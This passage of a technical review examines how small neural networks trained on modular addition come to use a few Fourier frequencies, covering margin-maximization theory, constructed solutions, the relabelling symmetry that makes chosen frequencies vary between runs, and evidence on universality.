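Doubling a frequency covers its weak pairs especially well, because two numbers half a turn apart become a full turn apart, which puts them on the same side of the circle. Zhong and colleagues found three fainter circles at double the main frequencies. These circles reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own and contributed little to the final predictions. The researchers suspect that the circles formed early to cover the weak pairs and that weight decay later shrank them, but they didn't test this. A wave and its double have a tiny combined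 margin, so the frequencies that best cover weak pairs aren't the ones that best separate the right answer from wrong ones.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the two transformers use different algorithms. They describe the input of a first-layer neuron as a wave in a with phase φ plus a wave in b with phase ψ, which equals

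$$2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)+\varphi-\psi}{2}\,\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)+\varphi+\psi}{2}$$

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, all the neurons of a frequency respond weakly to the same pairs. If the two phases vary independently, different neurons respond weakly to different pairs and can compensate for each other. Across hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found nearly equal phases in both kinds of transformer. They also examined the two transformers that Zhong and colleagues had released and found the pizza algorithm's disc in both. By contrast, MLPs that concatenate the vectors for a and b had widely spread phases and almost no dependence on a − b.

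The transformers with learned attention still had a wider spread of phases than the others, and one of the original measures for telling clocks from pizzas still had clearly different averages for the two groups. Both kinds of transformer seem to depend on a − b, but to different degrees, so weak pairs are probably a reason for both to use several frequencies. The same goes for the one-hot network of He and colleagues, whose neurons have equal phases by design.

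### Keeping only one, two or three circles

Ding and colleagues tested whether their MLPs needed several frequencies at p = 59. They removed all but one, two or three circles and tracked the test loss over 30,000 training steps. With one circle the network couldn't do the task, with two the loss was still considerable, and with three the loss came close to zero.

Small margins could explain the result here. For example, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 at the same modulus, a single wave of height 1 has a margin of 0.006, two have a margin between 0.14 and 0.34, depending on which two are used, and all three have a margin of 1.06. Weak pairs may not be the explanation, because this MLP joins the vectors for a and b end to end, like the networks in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found almost no dependence on a − b.

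The test measures what a network needs after its later layers have adapted to all of its circles, which can be more than the task requires. When Ding and colleagues started training with only the two frequencies that were strongest at the end of an earlier run, the network reached a very low loss.

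## Theories in which every frequency is used

The complete set of frequencies gives the largest margin when the total height of the waves is fixed. Morwani et al. prove that, for one type of network and one way of measuring the size of its weights, the best solution always contains every frequency. He et al. explain how a network with the complete set computes its answers. Both analyses assume one-hot inputs, and neither predicts the small sets of frequencies found in networks with a learned embedding.

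### The maximum-margin theorem

Each neuron in the network of Morwani and colleagues has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the possible answers. With m neurons, the output is

$$\text{logit}(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2\,w_i(c)$$

To compare networks of equal size, Morwani and colleagues measure size with the L2,3 norm. Let ‖ω‖ be the length of a neuron, meaning the square root of the sum of its 3p squared weights. The norm cubes these lengths, adds them up and takes the cube root:

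$$\|\theta\|_{2,3}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\omega_i\|^3\Big)^{1/3}$$

The theory concerns the network of norm 1 with the largest margin on its worst input pair. Wei and colleagues proved earlier that when the best solution under a penalty on this norm is rescaled to norm 1, its margin approaches that maximum as the penalty goes to zero.

For a prime p above 2 and at least 4(p−1) neurons, the largest margin is

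$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}$$

In any network that reaches it, each active neuron consists of three waves with the same frequency k and the same height λ:

$$u(a)=\lambda\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi ka}{p}+\varphi_u\Big),\quad v(b)=\lambda\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi kb}{p}+\varphi_v\Big),\quad w(c)=\lambda\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi kc}{p}+\varphi_u+\varphi_v\Big)$$

Each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, so it is twice the input phase when the two are equal.

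### Why each neuron has a single frequency

The margin is hard to maximize directly because a change to one neuron can change which pair is the worst and which wrong answer comes closest. Morwani and colleagues therefore start with the average margin over all pairs and all wrong answers. This average is never smaller than the worst margin, so an upper limit on the average is also an upper limit on the worst. The average is also a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so it can be optimized one neuron at a time.

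In terms of Fourier coefficients, a neuron contributes

$$\frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}|\hat u(k)|\,|\hat v(k)|\,|\hat w(k)|\,\cos\big(\varphi_u(k)+\varphi_v(k)-\varphi_w(k)\big)$$

The cosine is largest when the output phase equals the sum of the input phases. For a given amount of squared weight at frequency k, the product of the three sizes is largest when they are equal. A frequency that holds a share s of the neuron's squared weight then contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). Putting all the squared weight on one frequency gives 1, while splitting it evenly between two gives 2 × 0.5^(3/2), or about 0.71. The best neuron therefore has a single frequency, and any frequency does equally well.

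The remaining step is to combine such neurons so that the worst margin equals the average margin. Morwani and colleagues expand cos ω(a+b−c) into four products, such as cos ωa cos ωb cos ωc, and build each product from two neurons using the identity (x+y)² − (x−y)² = 4xy. This takes eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p−1) in total. When all frequencies have equal height, every wrong answer has the same logit and every pair has the same margin. The worst margin then equals the largest possible average margin, so no other network can have a larger worst margin.

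This construction's width of 4(p−1) isn't the minimum. A direct calculation shows that six neurons per frequency are enough, for example with input phases of 60j and 240j degrees for j = 0 to 5.

### Why no frequency can be missing

So far, the argument doesn't exclude a tie with some network that has fewer frequencies. But any network with the largest worst margin must also have the largest average margin. Its margin must therefore be the same for every pair and every wrong answer, and its logits must have the form

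$$\text{logit}(c)=F(a,b)+\gamma^*\cdot[c=a+b]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 otherwise. F can be any function of a and b, since it raises all candidate answers equally.

A single spike of this kind contains every frequency. The Fourier transform of the logits over a, b and c together has a coefficient of γ*p² at (k, k, −k) for every k from 1 to p−1. A neuron of a different frequency contributes nothing at that position, so each frequency needs at least one neuron of its own. Because these coefficients are all equal, the combined wave from each frequency's neurons must have the same height.

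If a network's neurons have the optimal form, the L2,3 norm allows the same total wave height however the network divides it among frequencies, so the earlier margins per frequency at p = 113 apply unchanged.

Morwani and colleagues also describe a quadratic network that works like a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair (a, b). Its weights are single spikes, so every neuron contains all frequencies at once. The network gets every pair right, but its margin at p = 71 is only about a sixth of the maximum, even when the weights in each neuron are balanced as well as possible. Margin maximization therefore gives a reason for networks to use waves instead of spikes, as well as a reason to use the complete set of frequencies.

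### Training the quadratic network

To see whether training approaches this solution, Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons on the complete table at p = 71, with a weak penalty on the L2,3 norm. They ran gradient descent for 40,000 steps, doubling the step size ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient shrinks exponentially late in training. The margin approached the theoretical maximum of 0.00046. Each neuron's input weights ended up with nearly all their signal at a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies.

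They also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty on the sum of squared weights. Its neurons covered the frequencies almost as evenly but were less pure, with the strongest frequency in each neuron typically accounting for about 90% of the signal.

Morwani and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. The theorem explains why a neuron would have a single frequency, but it doesn't fit the small number of frequencies in that transformer. They come closest to small sets in their results on other groups, which are systems of operations that can be combined, such as permutations. There, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. For the permutations of five objects, the best network uses every representation except the trivial one, but for some other groups it uses only a subset. So margin maximization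 doesn't always lead to a complete set, although it does for addition modulo a prime under this norm.

### What the norm does

The number 3 in the L2,3 norm matches the way a quadratic neuron scales, since its output grows as the cube of its length. A neuron with output c has a length proportional to c^(1/3). Suppose n identical neurons share the output instead. Each then has length (c/n)^(1/3), and the two ways of measuring size give

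$$\text{cubed lengths: } n\cdot\frac{c}{n}=c,\qquad\text{squared lengths: } n\cdot\Big(\frac{c}{n}\Big)^{2/3}=n^{1/3}\,c^{2/3}$$

Splitting across n neurons leaves the L2,3 norm unchanged, but it multiplies the penalty from ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, by n^(1/3). With eight neurons, the penalty doubles.

Morwani and colleagues chose the exponent because their proof relies on being able to divide an output among neurons. With the ordinary norm, the average margin of a quadratic network is largest when one neuron has all the weight. A single neuron can't produce the correct output for every pair, so the average and worst margins differ and the proof fails. The proof therefore doesn't show which solution is best under ordinary weight decay.

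The scaling suggests an answer, although the following calculation is an inference and not a published result. Suppose that every frequency needs a group of neurons of the same size and that all waves have equal height. Using more frequencies then increases the cost of splitting but lowers the total wave height needed for a given margin. For the sets at p = 113, the cost of reaching the same margin, relative to the complete set, is:

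| Frequencies | Sum of cubed lengths | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 650 | 20 |
| 14, 35 | 45 | 4.2 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 4.5 | 1.03 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 5.3 | 1.26 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| all 56 | 1 | 1 |

With cubed lengths, the complete set has the smallest penalty, as the theorem requires. With squared weights, the penalty for the five frequencies is 27% lower than for all 56. The penalty for one or two frequencies is still large because their margins are so small. Ordinary weight decay would therefore favour a small set in a quadratic network, but not the smallest possible one. The exact number depends on which frequencies are in the set, so the table is not a prediction of five.

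The ReLU experiment doesn't test this. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights multiplies its output by four, not eight, so the output grows as the square of the neuron's length. The ordinary weight decay penalty grows at the same rate, so splitting the output among more neurons doesn't increase it. A one-hot ReLU network with ordinary weight decay therefore has no such reason to drop frequencies, which agrees with the even distribution that Morwani and colleagues found.

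With a learned embedding, the output of a ReLU network again scales with the cube of the weights, because it depends on the product of three sets of weights: the embedding, the neurons' input weights and their output weights. All neurons of one frequency share that frequency's part of the embedding, so dividing the output among them still doesn't increase the sum of squared weights. Dividing it among K frequencies multiplies that sum by K^(1/3), as in the last column of the table. A second hidden layer also adds a third factor.

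This could explain why McCracken and colleagues found far fewer frequencies after adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer. However, the calculation compares only finished solutions, and it assumes a penalty on squared weights, which is not exactly how optimizers such as AdamW apply weight decay.

### Gromov's solution

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) had already given weights with which a two-layer quadratic network adds every pair correctly. The construction with eight neurons per frequency is a special case of Gromov's scheme.

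Solutions of this kind don't need carefully chosen phases if the network is wide enough. One can give successive neurons the frequencies 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting again at 1 after (p−1)/2. Each neuron gets two random input phases, and its output phase is their sum. The useful wave, cos ω(a+b−c), has the same phase in every neuron with a given frequency, so n such neurons make it n times as large. The other terms have random phases and partly cancel, so they typically grow only as the square root of n. Relative to the useful wave, these terms are about half as strong with four neurons per frequency as with one, and about a tenth as strong with 100.

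This explains why the network needs to be wide, but not why it would need every frequency. At a prime modulus, the same construction would also work with a small set of frequencies, given enough neurons. Gromov reports that various optimizers approximately find his weights, with and without a penalty on weight size, so training can evidently reach solutions of this type without the L2,3 norm.

### Full diversification

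He and colleagues call their network fully diversified if it meets three conditions. Every frequency has the same number N of neurons. Every neuron has the same strength s, which is its squared input height times its output height. And within each frequency, the phases are balanced so that

$$\sum_m e^{2i\varphi_m}=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_m e^{4i\varphi_m}=0$$

The balanced phases cancel the noise, which leaves cos ω(a+b−c) multiplied by the factor cos²(ω(a−b)/2) for each frequency. Since cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2, that product equals

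$$\frac{sN}{2}\cos\omega(a+b-c)+\frac{sN}{4}\Big[\cos\omega(2a-c)+\cos\omega(2b-c)\Big]$$

The factor has turned into two extra waves, which peak at the wrong answers 2a and 2b. Adding up all frequencies turns each wave into a spike:

$$\text{logit}(c)=\frac{sN}{2}\Big(-1+\frac{p}{2}[c=a+b]+\frac{p}{4}[c=2a]+\frac{p}{4}[c=2b]\Big)$$

For a = 3 and b = 8 at p = 23, the network's highest logit is at 11, the right answer. Two false peaks, at 6 and 16, rise half as far above the other candidates and halve the margin to sNp/8. If a = b, both extra peaks fall on the right answer and increase the margin. As the weights grow, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every pair.

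The false peaks also show that this network can't reach the theorem's maximum, which requires all wrong answers to tie. The networks of Morwani and colleagues avoid the peaks by giving a and b different phases.

### The test with 128 neurons

He and colleagues compared different numbers of frequencies at p = 23, with a fixed budget of 128 neurons of equal strength. They constructed these networks from waves instead of training them, kept the phases evenly spread and averaged the loss over all possible sets of each size:

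| Number of frequencies | Mean loss | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – |

For eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss is more than three times the mean, so a few poor sets must account for most of the average loss. The loss also depends on how widely the phases are spread. With all 11 frequencies but phases covering only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability.

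He and colleagues conclude that the fully diversified network makes the most efficient use of its parameters. That holds when the number and strength of neurons are fixed, but fixing them rules out an advantage that a small set of frequencies might have under ordinary weight decay. A network with four frequencies could drop the neurons for the other seven and enlarge the weights of the rest. If the groups of neurons were equally large and the sum of squared weights stayed the same, the total height of its waves would be about 1.7 times (√(11/4)) that of the complete network. The test doesn't show which of the two networks would have the lower loss.

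### Best solution and trained solution

The theorem identifies the best solution under one norm, but it doesn't establish that training finds it. The presence of every frequency in a trained network is weaker evidence for margin maximization than it might seem, because a wide one-hot network would almost certainly have all of them even if each neuron were assigned a frequency at random. Under random assignment, with 500 neurons and 35 frequencies at p = 71, the chance that any frequency would be missing is about 1 in 56,000. For the 512-neuron network of He and colleagues at p = 23, the chance is practically zero.

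Early training seems to work roughly this way. He et al. show that while the weights are small, lowering the loss amounts to increasing the average margin. As in the proof of the theorem, this average is a sum over separate neurons and treats all frequencies alike. Each neuron's starting weights determine which frequency it settles on, and nothing pushes it towards frequencies that no other neuron has.

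Later in training, the neurons do affect each other. The quadratic network of Morwani and colleagues came close to the largest margin, which requires nearly equal wave heights across frequencies. Random assignment alone would leave larger differences, so training probably evened them out. But in a quadratic network, the gradient on a neuron vanishes when all its weights are zero. If weight decay has removed every neuron of some frequency, the loss can't bring them back, even if the complete set would have a larger margin.

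Existing results on training without a penalty don't close this gap. Morwani and colleagues note that once the loss is low enough, the weights of networks like theirs tend towards a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Such a solution need not have the largest margin overall, and the relevant norm in these results is the ordinary one.

Training the quadratic network can also be unstable in practice. He and colleagues found that a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grew much faster than the others and came to dominate the output. They suggest normalizing the gradients to prevent this.

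### Assumptions that sparse networks break

Networks with few frequencies differ from the theorem's setting in up to six ways:

| Assumption | Typical sparse network | Effect of changing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| L2,3 norm | Ordinary weight decay | Unknown; Morwani and colleagues changed norm and activation together and still found all frequencies |
| Quadratic activation | ReLU | Unknown, for the same reason |
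| Complete table | 20–90% of the pairs | Unknown for the quadratic network; one-hot networks trained on 90% still learned all frequencies |
| At least 4(p−1) neurons | Sometimes fewer | Unknown for one-hot networks, but many wide networks with an embedding are also sparse |
| One-hot inputs | Learned embedding | Far fewer frequencies in the experiment of McCracken and colleagues |
| Vanishing penalty, best possible solution | Strong weight decay, limited training | Unknown |

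Only the one-hot input assumption has been tested directly, and that test didn't use the theorem's exact setting. The MLPs of Ding and colleagues have fewer than the 232 neurons the theorem requires at p = 59, but the transformer at p = 113 exceeds the required width of 448 and is still sparse.

Missing data is harder to rule out. The proof relies on averages over all pairs, which no longer apply when part of the table is hidden. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on the error for hidden pairs. The bound gets smaller as the training set grows and as the margin grows relative to the cube of the weights' size. A large enough margin on the visible pairs therefore guarantees good accuracy on the hidden ones, but the bound doesn't depend on which frequencies produce that margin.

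Neurons can also become periodic when a network trains on only half of the data. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports this in a network with 5,000 neurons, trained on half of all sums of four numbers mod 11. The paper measures how strongly each neuron concentrates on one frequency, so the result doesn't show whether the network as a whole used all five available frequencies.

One could isolate the effect of the norm fairly easily by training the quadratic one-hot network at p = 71 twice from the same starting weights, once with the L2,3 penalty and once with ordinary weight decay, and counting the frequencies that remain. If the penalty for splitting matters, the network trained with weight decay should lose some of its 35 frequencies. One could test the last assumption by gradually weakening the weight decay of an already sparse network as training continues, to see whether any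 missing frequencies return.

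## Why the chosen frequencies differ from run to run

Nanda and colleagues trained five transformers with the same settings and got five different sets of frequencies. At a prime modulus, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, so which frequencies survive depends only on chance differences between runs.

### Relabelling the numbers

Take a prime p and multiply every number by a fixed u that isn't a multiple of p. This gives each number a new name, and no two numbers get the same one. With p = 7 and u = 2, the names are:

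| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The addition table still holds under the new names, because ua + ub = u(a + b). For example, multiplying by u = 2 turns 3 + 5 = 1 (mod 7) into 6 + 3 = 2 (mod 7), which is also correct.

Renaming each number t as 2t mod 7 changes the frequencies. Suppose a neuron's weight for t is cos(2πkt/7). If t instead gets the weight that belonged to 2t, its weight becomes cos(2πk·2t/7), which has frequency 2k. Frequencies k and 7 − k give the same cosine at whole numbers, so 4 counts as 3 and 6 counts as 1. Frequency 1 therefore becomes 2, frequency 2 becomes 3, and frequency 3 becomes 1.

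Suppose we train two networks on the complete table. The second starts with the same weights as the first, but with its input and output weights reordered according to the new names. Both networks have the same loss, and every training step changes them in the same way apart from the reordering. If the first network ends up with frequency 1, the second ends up with frequency 2. When the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, both starting points are equally likely. Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 therefore have the same chance of surviving. The same argument works for any prime, since for any two frequencies, some u turns one into the other.

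The symmetry argument holds for plain gradient descent, Adam and AdamW because each applies the same rule to every weight. It also holds for training on a random part of the table, but only on average over all possible splits, since a particular split can slightly favour some frequencies. An input encoding that treats the numbers unequally breaks the symmetry altogether.

In large samples, networks select each frequency about equally often. McCracken and colleagues did 100,000 runs at each of the moduli 89 and 91, and every frequency appeared about 10,000 times. Chance alone would change such a count by only about 1%, although the researchers describe their counting method as approximate. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports a roughly uniform distribution over 151 networks with different starting weights and data splits. With three to five key frequencies per network, that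 sample is large enough to reveal a strong preference for one frequency, but too small to reveal a 10% preference.

Even when every frequency is equally likely to be chosen, some combinations can be more likely than others. At p = 113, multiplying by 8 turns the main transformer's set of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, which has the same margin and is equally likely. The 3,819,816 possible sets of five fall into 68,211 families of 56 equally likely sets, but one family can be more likely than another. For instance, networks could tend to avoid having both a frequency and its double without breaking the symmetry, because multiplying both by the same number leaves one of them the double of the other.

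### What breaks the tie

The chosen frequencies differ from run to run partly because the starting weights differ. If each number starts with 128 normally distributed entries, a frequency's initial signal typically deviates from the average by about 9%. The next section covers how this initial signal relates to whether a frequency survives.

Sager and colleagues isolated the effect of initialization at p = 31 by keeping the data split fixed. The logits of networks that differed only in their starting weights had a correlation of 0.446. If two networks each used m of the 15 frequencies at equal height, chosen independently, their average correlation would be m/15, so 0.446 is what chance would give for six or seven frequencies per network. Networks trained with different learning rules had correlations between 0.427 and 0.467, so changing the rule made about as much difference as changing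 the starting weights.

The training split also has some influence. At p = 113 with 30% of the table visible, a wave's average over the 3,830 visible pairs differs from its average over the whole table by roughly 1%, with the amount varying by frequency. These differences are smaller than the initial differences in signal, but the split affects the network throughout training, whereas the starting weights are drawn only once. No experiment here compares the two influences directly.

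Two runs can end with different frequencies even when they share the same starting weights and split. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a self-published record of training runs, describes two runs at p = 113 with the same configuration, seed and split. Both used the transformer design and settings of Nanda and colleagues. The earlier run ended with frequencies 6, 21, 26, 34 and 44, and the later one ended with all of these except 6. The earlier network was also slightly less accurate, with about 14 errors on the held-out pairs (99.84% test accuracy).

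575-lab attributes the difference to rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between sessions. Training can then amplify a tiny difference over thousands of steps. This explanation is plausible, but 575-lab describes only one pair of runs and reports no test of it, such as repeating the run with a fixed order of addition.

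575-lab concludes that the seed doesn't determine the number and identity of the frequencies. That is correct for this pair, but the two runs were still very similar. The later run's four frequencies were all among the earlier run's five, which would have a probability of only about 1 in 73,000 if the four were chosen at random. The starting weights and the split evidently determined those four, but not whether the fifth, frequency 6, would survive. The later run's checkpoints suggest that it nearly kept frequency 6 too, which grew to 2.8% of the embedding's variance by epoch 9,000 and then fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000.

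### How much overlap chance produces

Because the number of frequencies is small, two unrelated networks often have one in common. If each network uses m of n frequencies, chosen independently, the probability that they share none is

$$\frac{\binom{n-m}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

For the moduli 113 and 97, this gives:

| Frequencies in each network | Chance of sharing at least one | Chance of sharing at least two |
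|---|---|---|
| 4 of 56 (p = 113) | 26% | 2.2% |
| 5 of 56 (p = 113) | 38.5% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 48 (p = 97) | 44% | 7.7% |

Real networks fit these odds well. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained four more transformers of the same design at p = 113. The four networks' frequencies were 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18. With the five transformers of Nanda and colleagues, that makes nine networks and 36 pairs. If each network's frequencies were independent of the others', the expected number of shared frequencies would be 9.1, counting a frequency once for every pair that shares it. The actual number is 9. The data show no sign of a preference for particular frequencies, though nine networks are too few to rule out a mild one.

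One of these pairs shares two frequencies, 49 and 52, although the networks come from different papers and have different seed numbers. This isn't remarkable, because with 36 pairs, the chance that at least one shares two or more frequencies is about even.

The last row of the table applies to Manir and Rupa's two MLPs, which share frequencies 6 and 21, but its 7.7% is the chance for two networks chosen in advance. Manir and Rupa compared three networks, and the chance that at least one pair of them would share two or more frequencies is about one in six. They don't mention that the transformer also shares frequency 16 with the ReLU network.

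The relabelling symmetry also counts against reading the overlap as a sign of a common solution. Both MLPs may well add numbers in the same way, but at a prime modulus no method of adding with waves can favour frequencies 6 and 21 in particular, because multiplying the numbers by u would turn a network with these two frequencies into an equally good one with another pair. The overlap is therefore either a coincidence or the result of some accident that both runs had in common.

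All three networks used the same data split, and the two MLPs may also have had the same starting weights, though Manir and Rupa don't say so. Shared starting weights could explain the two shared frequencies, but they didn't determine the whole set, because the other three differ. One could test this by training both MLPs with many seeds and comparing the overlap between same-seed runs to the overlap between different-seed runs.

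### Composite moduli

When the modulus n isn't prime, the frequencies are no longer all interchangeable. Frequency k places the n numbers on n/gcd(k, n) different points, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Multiplying by u relabels the numbers properly only if u and n share no factor greater than 1, since otherwise two numbers would get the same label. This relabelling keeps the number of points the same, so it can turn a frequency only into one with equally many points.

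At modulus 66, this divides the 33 frequencies into seven groups. Ten frequencies put every number on its own point, while frequency 22 uses only three points and frequency 33 only two. The symmetry guarantees equal chances only within a group, so it allows the preference for exact cosets that McCracken and colleagues found at this modulus. They also found that MLPs had considerably fewer neurons for frequencies 22 and 33 than for others, and that a single wave fitted these neurons unusually well.

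At modulus 91, the symmetry would also have allowed networks to prefer some frequencies over others, but no preference appeared. One possible reason is that none of the frequencies is very coarse. Multiples of 13 still use seven points and multiples of 7 use 13, so a network may need about as many neurons for them as for a frequency that uses all 91. McCracken and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

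The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained at modulus 118, which is 2 × 59, show a clearer preference. Every even frequency maps t and t + 59 to the same point, so a network with only even frequencies could not distinguish these two numbers. All eight networks had at least one odd frequency. Five of them had frequency 59, which is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. If all frequencies were equally likely, only about one of the eight networks would be expected to have it, given how many frequencies they used. Frequency 59 may be easier to learn because it takes a single number to represent, while other frequencies need both a sine and a cosine.

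### Other groups

Chughtai and colleagues tested the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same things. They trained four MLPs and four transformers on each of seven groups, including addition mod 113 and mod 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and the permutations of five or six objects.

Their explanation of how the networks work generalizes the method of adding with waves. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

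$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}$$

This product is the identity matrix if c is the right answer, and no other matrix in the representation has a larger trace. For modular addition, each frequency ω has one representation, whose matrices are rotations of the plane, and the trace of the product is 2 cos ω(a+b−c).

A network could use six representations of the permutations of five objects. The simplest, the sign representation, assigns each permutation a single number that depends only on whether the permutation is even or odd. The standard representation and a variant that combines it with the sign both use 4 × 4 matrices. Two others use 5 × 5 matrices, and one uses 6 × 6.

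The learned representations also varied across 50 seeds. MLPs most often learned the sign and standard representations, less often the variant and the two 5 × 5 representations, and never the 6 × 6 one. Most networks had two key representations, but some had more.

Simplicity explains part of this. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn no representation larger than 4 × 4, because matrices of that size are enough to tell all 120 permutations apart, but some networks learned 5 × 5 representations. Size also can't explain why the standard representation was more common than its variant, since the two are equally large. Chughtai and colleagues say that the variant performs better for the same total weight. They conclude that networks are more likely to learn simpler representations, but don't always do so.

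The sign representation consistently appeared first. In the main network it emerged around epoch 250, while the standard representation emerged only around epoch 50,000. But the sign can't identify the answer on its own. Deleting it raised that network's loss to only 0.0006, while deleting the standard representation raised it to 7.23. A representation that is easy to learn early therefore isn't necessarily useful in the final network.

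The symmetry argument is consistent with networks learning some representations of the permutations of five objects more often than others. No relabelling that preserves this group turns one representation into another, so the argument doesn't imply that they are equally likely. The even permutations of five objects form a smaller group that allows a small test. A relabelling of this group swaps its two representations with 3 × 3 matrices, so these should be equally common. In the eight networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on this group, one appeared seven times and the other six.

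The number of representations also varied, and transformers consistently had fewer than MLPs. At p = 113, the transformers had three or four key frequencies and the MLPs had between 10 and 15. The MLP counts are probably too high, because Chughtai and colleagues counted a frequency as key if its correlation with the logits exceeded 0.005, which is low enough to include weak by-products. Of the 49 entries in the four lists, 27 are the double of another frequency in the same list, whereas about 10 would be expected if the frequencies were chosen independently. One MLP at modulus 118 had six frequencies, their six doubles and no others. Many of these doubles may be by-products of ReLU and not separate choices. Removing them would narrow the gap between MLPs and transformers but probably not close it.

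### Whether networks converge on the same features

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share underlying principles, but each network implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. The researchers see their results as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one, and conclude that studying a single network isn't enough to understand the others.

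The results at p = 113 are weaker evidence against strong universality than they seem. At a prime modulus, the symmetry between frequencies already implies that a network keeping only a few of them will keep a set that varies with the seed. A network that uses every frequency has the same set each time, so whether two runs agree depends largely on how many frequencies the networks keep. The results on permutation groups are better evidence, because the representations of these groups aren't interchangeable and networks could have settled on the same ones every time.

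Even the weak version depends on how one describes the shared principle. McCracken and colleagues point out that Stander and colleagues later found that networks trained on permutations under the same conditions used cosets instead of multiplying representation matrices. McCracken and colleagues propose approximate cosets as the common element in both tasks. That description covers more networks but is less specific about what any one of them has learned.

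Two runs that share a frequency may still have learned different things. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) compares six transformers with different seeds at p = 113 and cautions against equating frequency k in one run with frequency k in another. The numbers lie in the same order around the circle in both runs, but the later layers can process that circle differently.

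Two networks with different frequencies could still have the same solution, only relabelled. This is the case if multiplying every frequency in one set by some u, modulo p, gives the other set. No u does this for any pair of the nine transformers at p = 113, so they have nine different solutions even if relabelled copies count as the same.

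## Competition among frequencies in a learned embedding

In a 2024 workshop paper on mechanistic interpretability, Ding and colleagues studied whether the starting weights of small MLPs can be used to predict which frequencies the networks will keep. They compare frequencies to species that compete for limited resources, with only the fittest surviving. This is an early result about one kind of network. There is good evidence that a frequency's strength in the initial embedding affects its survival, but weaker evidence about how frequencies affect each other. Later work has studied these interactions mainly in networks without a learned embedding.

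### The starting position

Ding and colleagues train their MLPs (modulus 59, 128 embedding entries per number, two hidden layers of 100 neurons) on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5. Three to five of the 29 frequencies usually survive, meaning they still have a large signal at the end of training, while the signals of the others fall almost to zero. The two groups separate clearly on a logarithmic scale, so the exact cut-off matters little.

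All weights start as draws from a standard normal distribution. With 128 entries per number, the strongest frequency typically starts about 19% above the average signal and the weakest about 17% below it.

The dead frequencies were available at the start of training. A layer that reads the embedding can form any weighted sum of its 128 entries. Since there are only 59 numbers, for any frequency there is a weighted sum that gives exactly its cosine and another that gives its sine. Ding and colleagues tested how useful this is by freezing the random embedding and training only the MLP. Test loss was much lower when each number had more than 59 entries than when it had fewer.

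In ordinary training, weight decay removes 0.5% of each weight per step, or about 1% of each signal. If the loss did nothing to maintain a frequency, its signal would fall to about 1/23,000 of its initial value in 1,000 steps. A 19% head start offsets only about 17 steps of this decay, so it can matter only if training amplifies it. This could plausibly happen because a stronger wave in the embedding has more effect on the neurons' weights, and neurons that respond to a wave pass a larger gradient for it back to the embedding.

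### Initial signal

To measure the effect of the initial signal, Ding and colleagues generated ten embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the MLP weights and the data split. A frequency's survival rate is the fraction of these runs in which it survived. Across frequencies, survival rate and initial signal had a correlation of 0.85.

That relationship is strong, but it uses survival rates over 50 runs, which average out most of the random variation from the MLP's weights and the data split. If survival rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and four frequencies survived per run, for example, the correlation between initial signal and survival in a single run would be only about 0.37. Ding and colleagues stress that a large initial signal makes survival more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

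A correlation of 0.85 leaves 28% of the variation in survival rates unexplained. Some of this is sampling error, because a rate near 14% measured over 50 runs has a standard error of about five percentage points. The rest could come from other properties of the embedding, such as circularity, a score for how closely the numbers already lie on a circle at a given frequency. Ding and colleagues tested whether higher initial circularity improves a frequency's chances and found the evidence inconclusive.

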